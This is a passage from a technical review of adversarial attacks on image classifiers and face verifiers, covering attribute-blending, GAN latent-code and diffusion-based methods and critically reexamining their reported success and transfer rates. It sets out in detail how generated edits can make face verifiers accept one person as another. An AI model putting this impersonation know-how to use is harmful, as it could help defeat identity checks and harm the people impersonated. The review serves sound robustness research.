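The difference in goals is probably the most important. Joshi's search could push a face across the gender classifier's boundary at any point, while Qiu's had to bring the embedding close to one particular person's. The attributes also differed in their relevance to the task. Qiu's don't affect identity, and a verifier learns to ignore them because its training photographs show the same people with different expressions and hair. A moustache, by contrast, is useful for classifying gender.

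This explanation fits the finding of Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, that people who share an attribute, such as gender or race, occupy a common region of a recogniser's feature space, which they describe as a subsphere. Changing an attribute might move a face into a different region, but many people share that region and an impersonator has to match one particular person. Kim and colleagues used these regions to construct, without step-by-step optimisation, faces that look unlike the target person but are accepted by the recogniser. So attributes can help with impersonation, although their method relies on much more than changing one attribute of one photograph.

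One could test the effect of the goal separately by running attribute-space interpolation with the easier goal of making a verifier fail to recognise the person. Qiu and colleagues' released code includes an untargeted attack, but they compare the two blends using only the targeted one.

Joshi and colleagues tested how the number of attributes affects the attack, though only on their own classifiers, and found that searching over several attributes was generally more effective. But a single attribute was often enough to fool the gender classifier, so Qiu's restriction to one attribute can't explain a success rate near zero unless verifiers are much harder to fool than that classifier.

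The range is the least tested of the three, as neither group varied it to measure its effect. Joshi's searches with Fader Networks could go far beyond the training values, while $\alpha$ kept Qiu's attributes between the original value and the full edit. Joshi's results with AttGAN suggest that extreme values weren't essential against the gender classifier, because random draws from a much narrower range also caused many errors.

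Qiu's own comparison supports the view that the feature map gives the search useful freedom, since both blends used the same editor, attributes and verifiers. It shows that the additional weights make impersonation possible, but not how many the search needs. For instance, a blend with one weight per channel would have 512 weights, a number between those of the two blends.

### Transfer to other verifiers

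For the transfer tests, Qiu and colleagues took images that had fooled one verifier and tried them on the other three. They did the same with images from the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack. The results depend heavily on the thresholds.

| False-positive rate in the search | False-positive rate in the test | SemanticAdv (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 to 23.6 | 0.5 to 8.0 |
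| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 61.7 to 88.8 | 21.8 to 61.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0 to 0.5 | – |

This follows from the loss, because a search that uses the test's own threshold stops as soon as the first verifier accepts the face, and a second verifier with slightly different embeddings will usually reject it. A stricter search threshold brings the face much closer to the target person, which leaves a margin for disagreement between verifiers. When the test is equally strict, there is no such margin and almost no faces transfer.

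When one threshold was used throughout, 11 to 24% of images made against the softmax verifiers transferred, compared with fewer than 5% of those made against the cosine verifiers. The cosine verifiers accept pairs at larger distances (about 1.45, compared with about 1.2 for the softmax verifiers), so the search against them may stop after a smaller change. In 2020, Qiu and colleagues reported success rates of up to 67.7% on commercial face-comparison services.

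*Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) later reported lower success rates for SemanticAdv. It made adversarial images against two face verifiers and tested them on a third, using 1,000 pairs of faces each from FFHQ and CelebA-HQ and a false-positive rate of 1%. Success rates are given as percentages, first for FFHQ and then for CelebA-HQ.

| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
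| Projected gradient descent | 19.3 / 26.0 | 21.8 / 29.9 | 2.6 / 3.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 16.3 / 27.3 | 16.2 / 28.2 | 2.0 / 3.3 |
| SemanticAdv | 8.5 / 10.3 | 13.9 / 19.4 | 5.8 / 9.0 |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3 / 44.3 | 49.9 / 50.2 | 31.9 / 31.8 |

SemanticAdv transferred better than the two pixel attacks to FaceNet, whose architecture differs most from the others, but worse to IR152 and MobileFace. This conflicts with Qiu's finding that SemanticAdv beat Carlini-Wagner on every pair of verifiers. The results may differ partly because Jia and colleagues allowed the pixel attacks changes of up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 77 of the 255 brightness levels and plainly visible. SemanticAdv would also do badly if Jia and colleagues ran it without a margin beyond the test's threshold.

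Jia's own method starts from the latent code $m$ of the source face in StyleGAN, a generator known for realistic faces. It adds a direction $z_i$ for each of five attributes (smile, eyeglasses, moustache, blur and pale skin), each with its own noise $n_i$:

$$\hat{x}=G\Big(m+\sum_{i=1}^{5}(z_i+n_i)\Big).$$

Small networks learn to produce the noise, and a penalty keeps each $z_i+n_i$ close to the original direction. At each step, the method updates the noise for the attribute that most helps the impersonation. Because the formula adds the five noise vectors together, they act as a single free 512-dimensional displacement, which the attributes mainly guide. The group's ablation supports this reading, since success fell by only 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points when they stopped selecting attributes by importance. Most of the advantage over SemanticAdv must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps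 from StyleGAN's latent space.

Adv-Attribute also did less well when others tested it. *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023) reports that it succeeded 84 to 86% of the time in what appear to be the white-box tests and 23 to 32% of the time on other verifiers. The paper reports better transfer for its own method, which changes only a small patch of the face. The studies used different settings, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, both SemanticAdv and Adv-Attribute transferred less well in a competitor's tests than in their developers' own, so it seems sensible to discount the developers' figures somewhat.

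*DiffAttack* (2026) criticises GAN-based attacks because they usually need retraining for each new target person and can produce only images that the GAN can generate. SemanticAdv doesn't need this retraining, since it uses one StarGAN for everyone and optimises only the blending weights. It is still limited by what its generator can produce, which is one reason why recent face attacks, including *DiffAttack*, use diffusion models.

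### A perturbation hidden in the blend

The attribute name attached to a successful SemanticAdv image, such as "pale skin", suggests that the verifier failed because the skin became paler, but the cause could instead be a perturbation hidden in the blend, much like that of a pixel attack.

Good evidence supports the objection. The full edit alone almost never fools a verifier, while the same edit with optimised weights nearly always does at the looser threshold. The search has more than ten weights for every pixel value, and most of the blends it can reach don't correspond to any amount of the attribute. In a comment on the plain edited images, Qiu and colleagues themselves attribute the success to adversarial perturbations that the interpolation adds.

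The choice of attribute affects how often the search succeeds. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, searches with a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows succeeded in fewer than half of cases, while those with pale skin or eyeglasses succeeded considerably more often. Pale skin and eyeglasses also worked better than arched eyebrows when Qiu and colleagues attacked a landmark detector, a model that locates the eyes, mouth and other points of a face. The attack tried to make the detector place the eyes in rotated positions. On unaltered photographs, the detector's error relative to the rotated positions was 28.0. The search reduced it to 8.6 with eyeglasses and 10.7 with pale skin, but only to 23.4 with arched eyebrows. SemanticAdv's changes are concentrated on the part of the face that the attribute affects, while the Carlini-Wagner attack spreads its changes evenly.

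Qiu and colleagues conclude that verifiers are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour, but a hidden perturbation would produce the same pattern. Pale skin alters most of the face, so the two feature maps should differ in many entries, and the interpolation weights can change the image a lot. Arched eyebrows alter a small area, so the weights can change the image less. The success rates may therefore reflect the size of each edit more than the verifier's sensitivity to the attribute.

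A second argument against the objection comes from a baseline that edits the face with StarGAN and then adds a Carlini-Wagner perturbation to the pixels. If SemanticAdv were only an edit plus pixel noise, its images and the baseline's should transfer equally well. The table shows how well images made against the 101-layer softmax verifier transfer when tested at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000.

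| False-positive rate in the search | Attack | 50 layers, softmax (%) | 50 layers, cosine (%) | 101 layers, cosine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Carlini-Wagner | 3.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | StarGAN, then Carlini-Wagner | 3.5 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | SemanticAdv | 10.8 | 20.2 | 23.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Carlini-Wagner | 53.0 | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | StarGAN, then Carlini-Wagner | 61.5 | 57.0 | 69.5 |
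| 1 in 10,000 | SemanticAdv | 86.2 | 83.7 | 88.8 |

SemanticAdv transfers better in all six comparisons, so its perturbation isn't ordinary pixel noise on top of an edit. The edit contributes a little, since adding it to the pixel attack helped in five of the six cases. But the larger gain came from blending feature maps, which could help even if the verifier doesn't react to the attribute. Each location in $f_0$ corresponds to a block of at least 4 by 4 pixels, so the decoder may turn changes there into coarser patterns than a pixel attack produces. Coarser patterns could well transfer better and explain why blurring and JPEG compression weakened SemanticAdv less than the pixel attack.

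A more direct test would replace the edited face's feature map with the original map plus random changes of the same size. If the search succeeded just as often, the attribute would be irrelevant to the error. On the present evidence, the attribute determines where and how far the picture can change, and the optimised weights cause the mistake. So even if SemanticAdv works well with pale skin, that doesn't show that the verifier handles pale people badly.

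In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden perturbations in two newer face attacks. Both try to stop a verifier from recognising a person, which is easier than impersonation. DiffPrivate searches the latent space of a diffusion model. BoundStyle, the group's own attack, adds a displacement $\delta$ to a face's latent code in StyleGAN3 and keeps the length of $\delta$ below a fixed limit.

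Filters that remove fine noise should help a verifier against a hidden perturbation but do little against a real change of age or pose. These filters raised accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points under DiffPrivate and by at most 6 under BoundStyle. Shapira and colleagues also used a Fourier transform to separate each attack's changes into broad and fine patterns. They found that BoundStyle's changes were broader and that its main directions of change corresponded to ageing, pose and illumination. They conclude that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible perturbations to its visible edits and that BoundStyle shows no clear signs of doing so.

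BoundStyle also transfers better than DiffPrivate to other verifiers. Shapira and colleagues measure transfer by dividing an attack's success rate on other verifiers by its rate on the verifier attacked, so 1 means perfect transfer. BoundStyle scored 0.76 and 0.86 on two collections of photographs, while DiffPrivate scored 0.43 and 0.68. This fits the idea that verifiers share weaknesses to visible changes more than to fine noise.

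The scores may also reflect edits that changed who the face appeared to be. They come from the largest displacements the group tried, where people also became much worse at telling that the edited face belonged to the same person. Every good verifier should reject a face that appears to belong to someone else, so the attack would seem to transfer well even if the verifiers made no mistake.

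## Searching the latent code of a class-conditional generator

The attacks on face models start from a photograph of a real person, but Song and colleagues start from a class label. They fix the label $y$ of a generator $g(z,y)$, for example to the handwritten digit 3, and change only the latent code $z$ until the target model classifies the generated image as another digit. There is no original image to compare the result with, so the image stays a 3 only if the generator has learned its classes well.

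### The loss

Song and colleagues use an auxiliary classifier GAN, which adds a classifier $c$ to the usual generator and discriminator. The classifier learns to label both real and generated images, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real and that $c$ assigns to the requested class. They trained the GAN on every image in each dataset, including the test images, assuming that attackers can collect plenty of data.

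The search draws a random code $z^0$ from a normal distribution, starts there, and minimises the sum of three terms, with a weight of $\lambda_1$ on the second and $\lambda_2$ on the third:

$$\mathcal{L}_0=-\log f(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})),$$
$$\mathcal{L}_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\},$$
$$\mathcal{L}_2=-\log c(y_{\text{source}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})).$$

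The first term pushes the target model $f$ towards the wrong label. In an untargeted attack, this is the wrong label to which $f$ currently assigns the highest probability. The second term penalises each of the code's $m$ entries that moves more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value. The third falls as the auxiliary classifier grows more confident in the intended label.

Each search runs for 100 to 500 gradient steps. If the target model doesn't give the wrong answer by then, the algorithm discards the code and starts again from a new one. The target model therefore misclassifies every finished image, so the published success rates measure only how often the label was preserved.

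### What each term prevents

Song and colleagues explain the purpose of each term but report no experiment that removes them one at a time. Without $\mathcal{L}_0$, nothing would direct the search toward an error, and it would return an ordinary generated digit. They expect that without $\mathcal{L}_1$ the search might end at the same picture for each class wherever it started.

$\mathcal{L}_1$ probably protects image quality as well. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, searched the latent code of a GAN that draws logos, with a penalty that keeps the code typical of those the GAN saw in training. If the entries of $z$ have mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the penalty is

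$$\log\frac{1}{\hat\sigma}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2+\hat\mu^2}{2}-\frac12,$$

which is zero at $\hat\mu=0$ and $\hat\sigma=1$ and about 0.81 if the standard deviation doubles. When they switched the penalty off, the codes drifted to values that the GAN had almost certainly never met, and the logos looked visibly worse. Their penalty is looser than Song's in one respect, because it lets the code travel any distance as long as its entries still look like normal draws.

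Song's loss heavily penalizes moving far from the starting code. With $\lambda_1=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, moving every entry of the code by 0.3 adds 20 to the loss, while raising the target model's confidence in the wrong label from 1% to nearly 100% subtracts only about 4.6. The search therefore has to find an error close to its starting code, so much of its success may come from the restarts.

$\mathcal{L}_2$ is meant to preserve the class. It relies on the hypothesis that the auxiliary classifier and the target model make fairly unrelated mistakes, so an image that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. But Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero in all their experiments on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, so the term had no effect on those results. The auxiliary classifier is also a weak independent check, because the generator was trained to make images that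 this same classifier assigns to the intended class.

### Adding pixel noise

In a second version of the attack, the search also adjusts the pixels directly:

$$x=g(z,y)+\epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is an array the size of the image. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. The search optimises $z$ and $\tau$ together, so it can reach images that the generator alone cannot produce. An ordinary pixel attack is nearly a special case of this search, in which a list of test images replaces the generator and $z$ is a fixed position in the list.

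Song and colleagues assume that small noise does not change the label. On MNIST they set $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$ to 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. That is hardly small, since they describe digits from a pixel attack with a bound of 0.31 as obviously altered.

### Certified defences

The first experiment used two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and the other by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong. Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted images per digit against each classifier, without adding noise, and had crowd workers label them.

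| Defence | Images that people gave the intended label (%) | Certified limit for pixel changes up to 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 86.6 | 35.0 |
| Kolter and Wong | 88.8 | 5.8 |

The percentages for the digit 1 were much lower than for the others, at 48.3% and 57.3%. Without it, the averages would be about 91% and 92%. A 1 is a single stroke, so there may be few ways to make it unusual while keeping it readable as a 1.

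Song and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't refute the certificates, because the certificates cover only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel to a given image. Two people's 3s usually differ by almost the full brightness range in at least one pixel, because one has ink where the other has paper. A newly drawn 3 therefore normally lies outside every certified region, so the classifier can misclassify it without violating any certificate.

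The two columns also measure different things. The certified limit is the largest share of existing digits on which a pixel attack could succeed. The other figure is a share calculated only among images that had already fooled the classifier. With a perfect generator, it would be 100% even for a classifier that misread one digit in 10,000, because the search would continue until it found a misread digit. So the experiment shows that readable digits outside the certified regions can fool these classifiers, but it doesn't show how common such digits are.

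### Adversarially trained models

The second experiment was targeted and used 100 images for each pair of source and target classes. The attacked classifiers were adversarially trained on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (faces, classified by gender). The table gives success rates in per cent, and the first column is for projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step pixel attack.

| Dataset | PGD | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
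|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The PGD figures mainly show how robust each model is to small changes. Song and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, since the pixel attacks were untargeted and bounded. PGD succeeded on most SVHN images, so the SVHN model wasn't very robust. CelebA has only two source-target pairs, so its figure is probably based on about 200 images, compared with 9,000 for MNIST.

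Noise helped on SVHN and hurt on CelebA. Because every finished image fools the target model with or without noise, the difference comes from how people labelled the images. Noise might help by letting the latent code stay closer to its starting point, and it might hurt by degrading the image, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Transfer

To test transfer, Song and colleagues took the images made against the adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those that people had given the intended label, and ran other classifiers on them. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

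| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

Without noise, the images fooled the other classifiers 5 to 23% of the time. Transfer was this modest partly because the loss involves only one target model and the search stays close to a random code, so it tends to find errors specific to that model. Filtering by human labels also removed most of the ambiguous digits, which would probably have fooled several classifiers at once. The network with ordinary training still classified 95.1% of the images correctly, which suggests that most were clear digits that exposed a weakness specific to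 the adversarially trained network.

Noise improved transfer to every classifier except Raghunathan's. It could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is three times the limit that the two certificates cover.

### Whose mistake is it?

The loss $\mathcal{L}_0$ falls whether the target model misclassifies a 5 as a 3 or the generator draws a 3 when given the label 5, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

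Generator mistakes become a bigger problem as target models improve. Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit for 1% of codes, and the target model reads those drawings as people do but misreads 9% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 random codes, about 100 give a wrong drawing and about 890 give a genuine model error, so the generator causes a tenth of the disagreements between the model's prediction and the requested digit. If a better model misreads only 0.25% of the correct drawings, genuine errors fall to about 25, and the generator causes 80% of the disagreements. A gradient search doesn't sample codes at random, but it can exploit either kind of failure. Human labels are therefore most needed when the target model is most robust.

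Song's workers chose from a button for each possible label and an "N/A" button for pictures that looked illegitimate or fitted no class. In a trial on real MNIST digits, the majority vote of five workers matched the true label 99.6% of the time, so careless labelling can explain little of the 11 to 15% of MNIST images that failed.

Workers can disagree about an image even when a majority choose the same label. All five agreed on only about 40 to 55% of the adversarial images, depending on the dataset. Brown and colleagues' contest required judges to be unanimous, so roughly half of Song's images would not count under its rules.

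It makes little sense to ask whether the generator or the target model is wrong when the two are trained together. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) reports a 92.86% success rate for targeted attacks on MNIST, but the classifier under attack is the GAN's own discriminator, whose training loss rewards it for giving generated images the target label. The success rate therefore measures how well the two networks were trained to agree on that label, and is little evidence of how the attack would perform against a separately trained classifier.

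### The argument for imperfect generators

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to blame the target model. They consider a random matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, whose entries are independent and no larger than $K$ in size. If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average change per output is at most

$$4\epsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\left(m\log 2+\log\frac1\delta\right)}{n}}+\epsilon K m.$$

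The bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs, so it is larger for a classifier, which maps many inputs to few outputs, than for a generator, which does the reverse. With 100 latent numbers, 784 pixels, 10 classes and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about $112\,\epsilon K$ for the generator and $1{,}613\,\epsilon K$ for the classifier. Song and colleagues conclude that when a small change in the code alters the predicted label, the classifier is more likely to be the cause than the generator.

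They call the assumptions strong and say they haven't proved the result for nonlinear networks. To apply it, they treat each network as linear near a given input and assume the entries of its derivative matrix are bounded and independent. Independence is implausible for a good generator, because neighbouring pixels have to change together to move a stroke. The argument also compares two upper bounds, which may not reflect how much either network's output changes, and it uses the same $K$ for both.

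Another problem is that the bound limits only the average change per pixel. Turning a 1 into a 7 takes one extra stroke, so the class can change while the average change stays small. The human labels are much better evidence than the argument from the bound. They show that the target model misclassified the image in most cases, but that the generator drew something wrong or unreadable in a substantial minority.

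### Searching around a given image

Zhao and colleagues avoid drawing from scratch by starting at the code of an existing image. They train their inverter $I$ to do two things: the generator $G$ should rebuild $x$ from $I(x)$, and the inverter should recover $z$ from $G(z)$. The attack then looks for

$$z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x).$$

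The simpler algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, the widening search described earlier, widens the range in steps of 0.01, tests 5,000 codes at each step and keeps the closest one that succeeds. Their second algorithm starts with a wide range and repeatedly halves it, and is about four times as fast. Neither algorithm needs gradients, so they could attack a random forest, a classifier that has no gradients because it is made of decision trees.

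They say both algorithms are guaranteed to find an adversarial example, but the algorithms would also return a supposed adversarial example against a perfect classifier. Their GAN takes no label and can draw every digit, so a wide enough search will eventually reach an image of a different digit, and a perfect classifier will correctly change its answer. Song's method fixes the generator's label, which makes this less likely.

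The distance $\|z^*-I(x)\|$ is still informative, since across 80 classifiers it was generally larger for the more accurate ones. It averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy. One would expect this if an accurate classifier changes its prediction only near the point where the digit itself changes.

In a pilot study with 20 digits, people said that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. Participants were not asked which digit they saw. Because LeNet was the better classifier, the search had to go further out in the latent space, where the generator's images were worse and the label was presumably less reliable.

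### Training a generator to attack

All these methods run a new search for every image. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, put the search into training instead. They first train an ordinary class-conditional generator, $G_{\text{original}}$. Then they copy it and train the copy, $G_{\text{attack}}$, on the loss

$$\alpha\,H\big(f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)),\,y_t\big)+\beta\,\big\|G_{\text{original}}(z,y)+\rho-G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\big\|_2.$$

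The first part is the cross-entropy $H$, which falls as the target model assigns more probability to the wrong label $y_t$. The second keeps each image close to what the original generator would have produced from the same code, apart from a little random noise $\rho$. After training, almost any code yields an image that fools the target model. Generating 1,000 images took 0.2 seconds, excluding training, compared with at least 2.5 minutes for Song's method.

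Wang and colleagues reran Song's attack and compared it with their own on four MNIST classifiers trained on PGD examples. Their attack succeeded 90.0 to 99.7% of the time, and Song's succeeded 44.5 to 87.8% of the time. People didn't label the generated images, so these rates can include the generator's mistakes. Wang and colleagues presumably counted failed searches too, because every finished image in Song's procedure fools the target model and the rates for Song's attack would otherwise be 100%.

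They offer a proof that the adversarial images follow almost the same distribution as real ones, provided that $G_{\text{attack}}$ stays extremely close to $G_{\text{original}}$. But if the two generators' images are nearly identical, the method amounts to a small pixel perturbation, which is what adversarial training protects against. The high success rates on adversarially trained models suggest that the images differ by more than the proof assumes. The second stage of training checks the class only indirectly, through the distance to the image from $G_{\text{original}}$.

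### Changing a few layers of StyleGAN

Song's latent code affects the whole picture. StyleGAN, the generator behind some of the face attacks, allows finer control. It converts $z$ into style variables for each of its 18 layers and adds random noise at every layer. In a model trained on bedrooms, the early layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers control the furniture, and the late layers control colours and materials. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) searches the style variables or the noise, and can restrict the search to a chosen group of layers.

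Each step moves every chosen variable by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, much like a repeated Fast Gradient Sign Method. For targeted attacks on scene photographs, the step is 0.005 for styles and 3 to 15 steps are usually enough, so each style variable usually moves by at most about 0.075. Changing the noise took 4.5 steps on average, compared with 9.1 for styles, but the noise steps were much larger, at 0.2. The noise changes are barely visible, so this version may be close to the hidden perturbations suspected in SemanticAdv.

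Crowd workers labelled 4,800 of the images, which came from ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats. The majority vote of three workers matched the intended class for 98.7% of the style images and 99.7% of the noise images, far better than Song's results. The small steps and the early stop probably help. The generator may also help if Poursaeed and colleagues used a separate StyleGAN for each category, as their bedroom example suggests, because a generator trained only on bedrooms is unlikely to produce a kitchen.

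Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a classifier with randomised smoothing, a certified defence that classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies of it. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 21.7% on style images and 37.8% on noise images. They describe the defence as broken, but its guarantee covers only small $L_2$ changes, and they report large $L_p$ distances between their original and adversarial images.

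The workers labelled only the scenes, cars and cats. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a gender classifier on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of celebrity faces, and noticed that the search made some women's faces more masculine and removed some men's beards. Without human labels for those faces, it's unclear how many of the classifier's new predictions were wrong.

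## Searching with diffusion models

The GANs in the earlier searches each covered a narrow range of pictures, such as digits, faces or bedrooms. Diffusion models trained on large, mixed collections can draw most everyday scenes, so a search can target classifiers for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. *VENOM* (2025) reports that GAN attacks produced poor images and had low success rates on collections of that size. Diffusion models also build an image in many steps, so a search can intervene at more points.

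### How a diffusion model builds an image

Training adds noise to real images. If $z_0$ is an image and $\epsilon$ is an array of random noise, the noised version at step $t$ is

$$z_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;z_0.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last step, $T$. The denoiser network, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, learns to predict the noise. The condition $c$ can be a class label or text.

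Generation runs the other way, from pure noise $z_T$ to a finished image. In DDIM, a common version with no randomness after the start, each step first estimates the finished image and then puts back slightly less noise than before:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta.$$

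The estimate is poor when there is a lot of noise, which is why the model needs many steps. If the denoiser's prediction is off by 0.2, the estimate is off by 0.15 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$ but by 0.98 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.04$.

DDIM inversion applies the same rule backwards to find a noise array that reproduces a given photograph. It serves the same purpose as Zhao's inverter but needs no extra network. The reproduction is only approximate because each backward step has to use the noise predicted from the neighbouring, less noisy state.

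Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that it denoises the compressed codes of an autoencoder instead of pixels. The encoder compresses a 256 by 256 pixel image from 196,608 values to 4,096. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, here a list of vectors, which the denoiser uses at every step.

Many models strengthen the condition by classifier-free guidance. The denoiser predicts the noise once with the condition and once without it, and the sampler uses

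$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+s)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-s\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t),$$

a point on the line through the two predictions, beyond the conditional one.

A search can change the autoencoder's code, the noise or a half-denoised state, the guidance at each step, or the text embedding. Only searching the text embedding changes the condition. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) searches the autoencoder's code without a condition. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2025) mainly searches the noise and keeps the text fixed, but one variant searches the text embedding. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) fixes a class label and alters the guidance.

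### Changing the autoencoder's code

Shaar and colleagues borrow Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder but never run its denoiser. They encode a photograph $x$, then adjust the code $z$ to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\ell\big(f(r(D(z))),\,y\big)\big]+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,|D(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big).$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $f$ is a surrogate classifier, $\ell$ is its loss on the correct label $y$, and $r$ is a random resize and crop. The second term penalises pixel values that move more than $\epsilon=16/255$ from the original. The search takes 150 steps with Adam and averages the loss over four random transformations at each step. The decoder produces $256\times256$ images and ImageNet classifiers usually take $224\times224$, so a change must survive resizing to be useful. Every ten steps the method also smooths the change in the code, which makes the attack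 somewhat less successful but improves the images.

Shaar and colleagues compared their attack with DiffAttack, a 2023 method that searches a partly noised latent (not the 2026 face attack of the same name). They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and nine classifiers, five convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives success rates in per cent. The published averages include the surrogate, on which the attack is white-box, so the table also gives averages over the other eight models.

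| Surrogate | Latent Transfer Attack, all nine | Latent Transfer Attack, other eight | DiffAttack, all nine | DiffAttack, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 51.1 | 45.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 59.8 | 56.1 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 65.7 | 61.8 |

The best of six pixel attacks averaged 83.4%, 90.6% and 79.3% over all nine models. The latent search's advantage over these attacks comes largely from its results on transformers. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the strongest pixel attack did better on the convolutional networks VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3, while the latent search did better on all four transformers.

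These attacks changed the images by different amounts. The penalty on large pixel changes is weak. With $\lambda=10$, exceeding the limit by 0.1 (about 26 brightness levels) at every pixel adds only 1 to the loss, and fooling the surrogate can easily lower the loss by more than that. When Shaar and colleagues varied the limit from 4/255 to 32/255, the average success rate stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%, so the limit can hardly have restricted the search.

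The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures pixel error and is higher for closer copies, supports this. An image that kept every change within 16/255 would score at least 24.05 decibels. The latent search averaged 22.3, 22.0 and 18.8 decibels for the three surrogates, while the pixel attacks scored 24.9 to 27.8. The latent search's lead over the pixel attacks therefore comes partly from changing the image more.

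VGG-16 is the surrogate with the highest transfer, but it also has the lowest PSNR, which means its images were changed the most. Shaar and colleagues attribute the high transfer to VGG's simple, generic features, but the larger changes explain it at least as well. Generic features should also have helped the pixel attack that was strongest with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, yet that attack fell from 90.6% to 67.5% when VGG-16 was used instead.

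DiffAttack also exceeds the pixel limit, but its images look closer to the originals than those from the latent search. On LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a trained network's features, DiffAttack scores 0.12 to 0.15 and the latent search scores 0.23 to 0.32. Guo and colleagues note that stronger changes usually make an attack both more successful and more visible. A fair comparison would hold LPIPS equal, which would probably shrink the gap of 33 to 39 points in average success.

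### Searching through the denoising steps

According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffAttack inverts a photograph to a latent, then updates that latent by passing the classifier's gradient back through the denoising steps. Two further terms concern attention, the mechanism by which the denoiser relates parts of its input to one another. One disturbs the cross-attention between the picture and the text, and the other keeps the layout in place by preserving the self-attention between parts of the picture.

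Passing a gradient back through the steps takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store every step's intermediate results. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen et al., 2026) found that memory use in existing attacks grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. These attacks therefore often carry the noising process only a tenth of the way, which limits how much the search can change the picture's structure.

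Pan and colleagues' remedy is a denoising rule that runs exactly in reverse. They process two copies of the latent, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and update each with noise predicted from the other:

$$u^x=a\,z^x+b\,\epsilon_\theta(z^y),\qquad u^y=a\,z^y+b\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers for each step. Given $u^x$ and $u^y$, the second equation yields $z^y$, and the first then yields $z^x$. A further mixing of the two copies is reversible as well. The program can thus recompute each state when it needs it, and the memory for the chain no longer grows with the number of steps.

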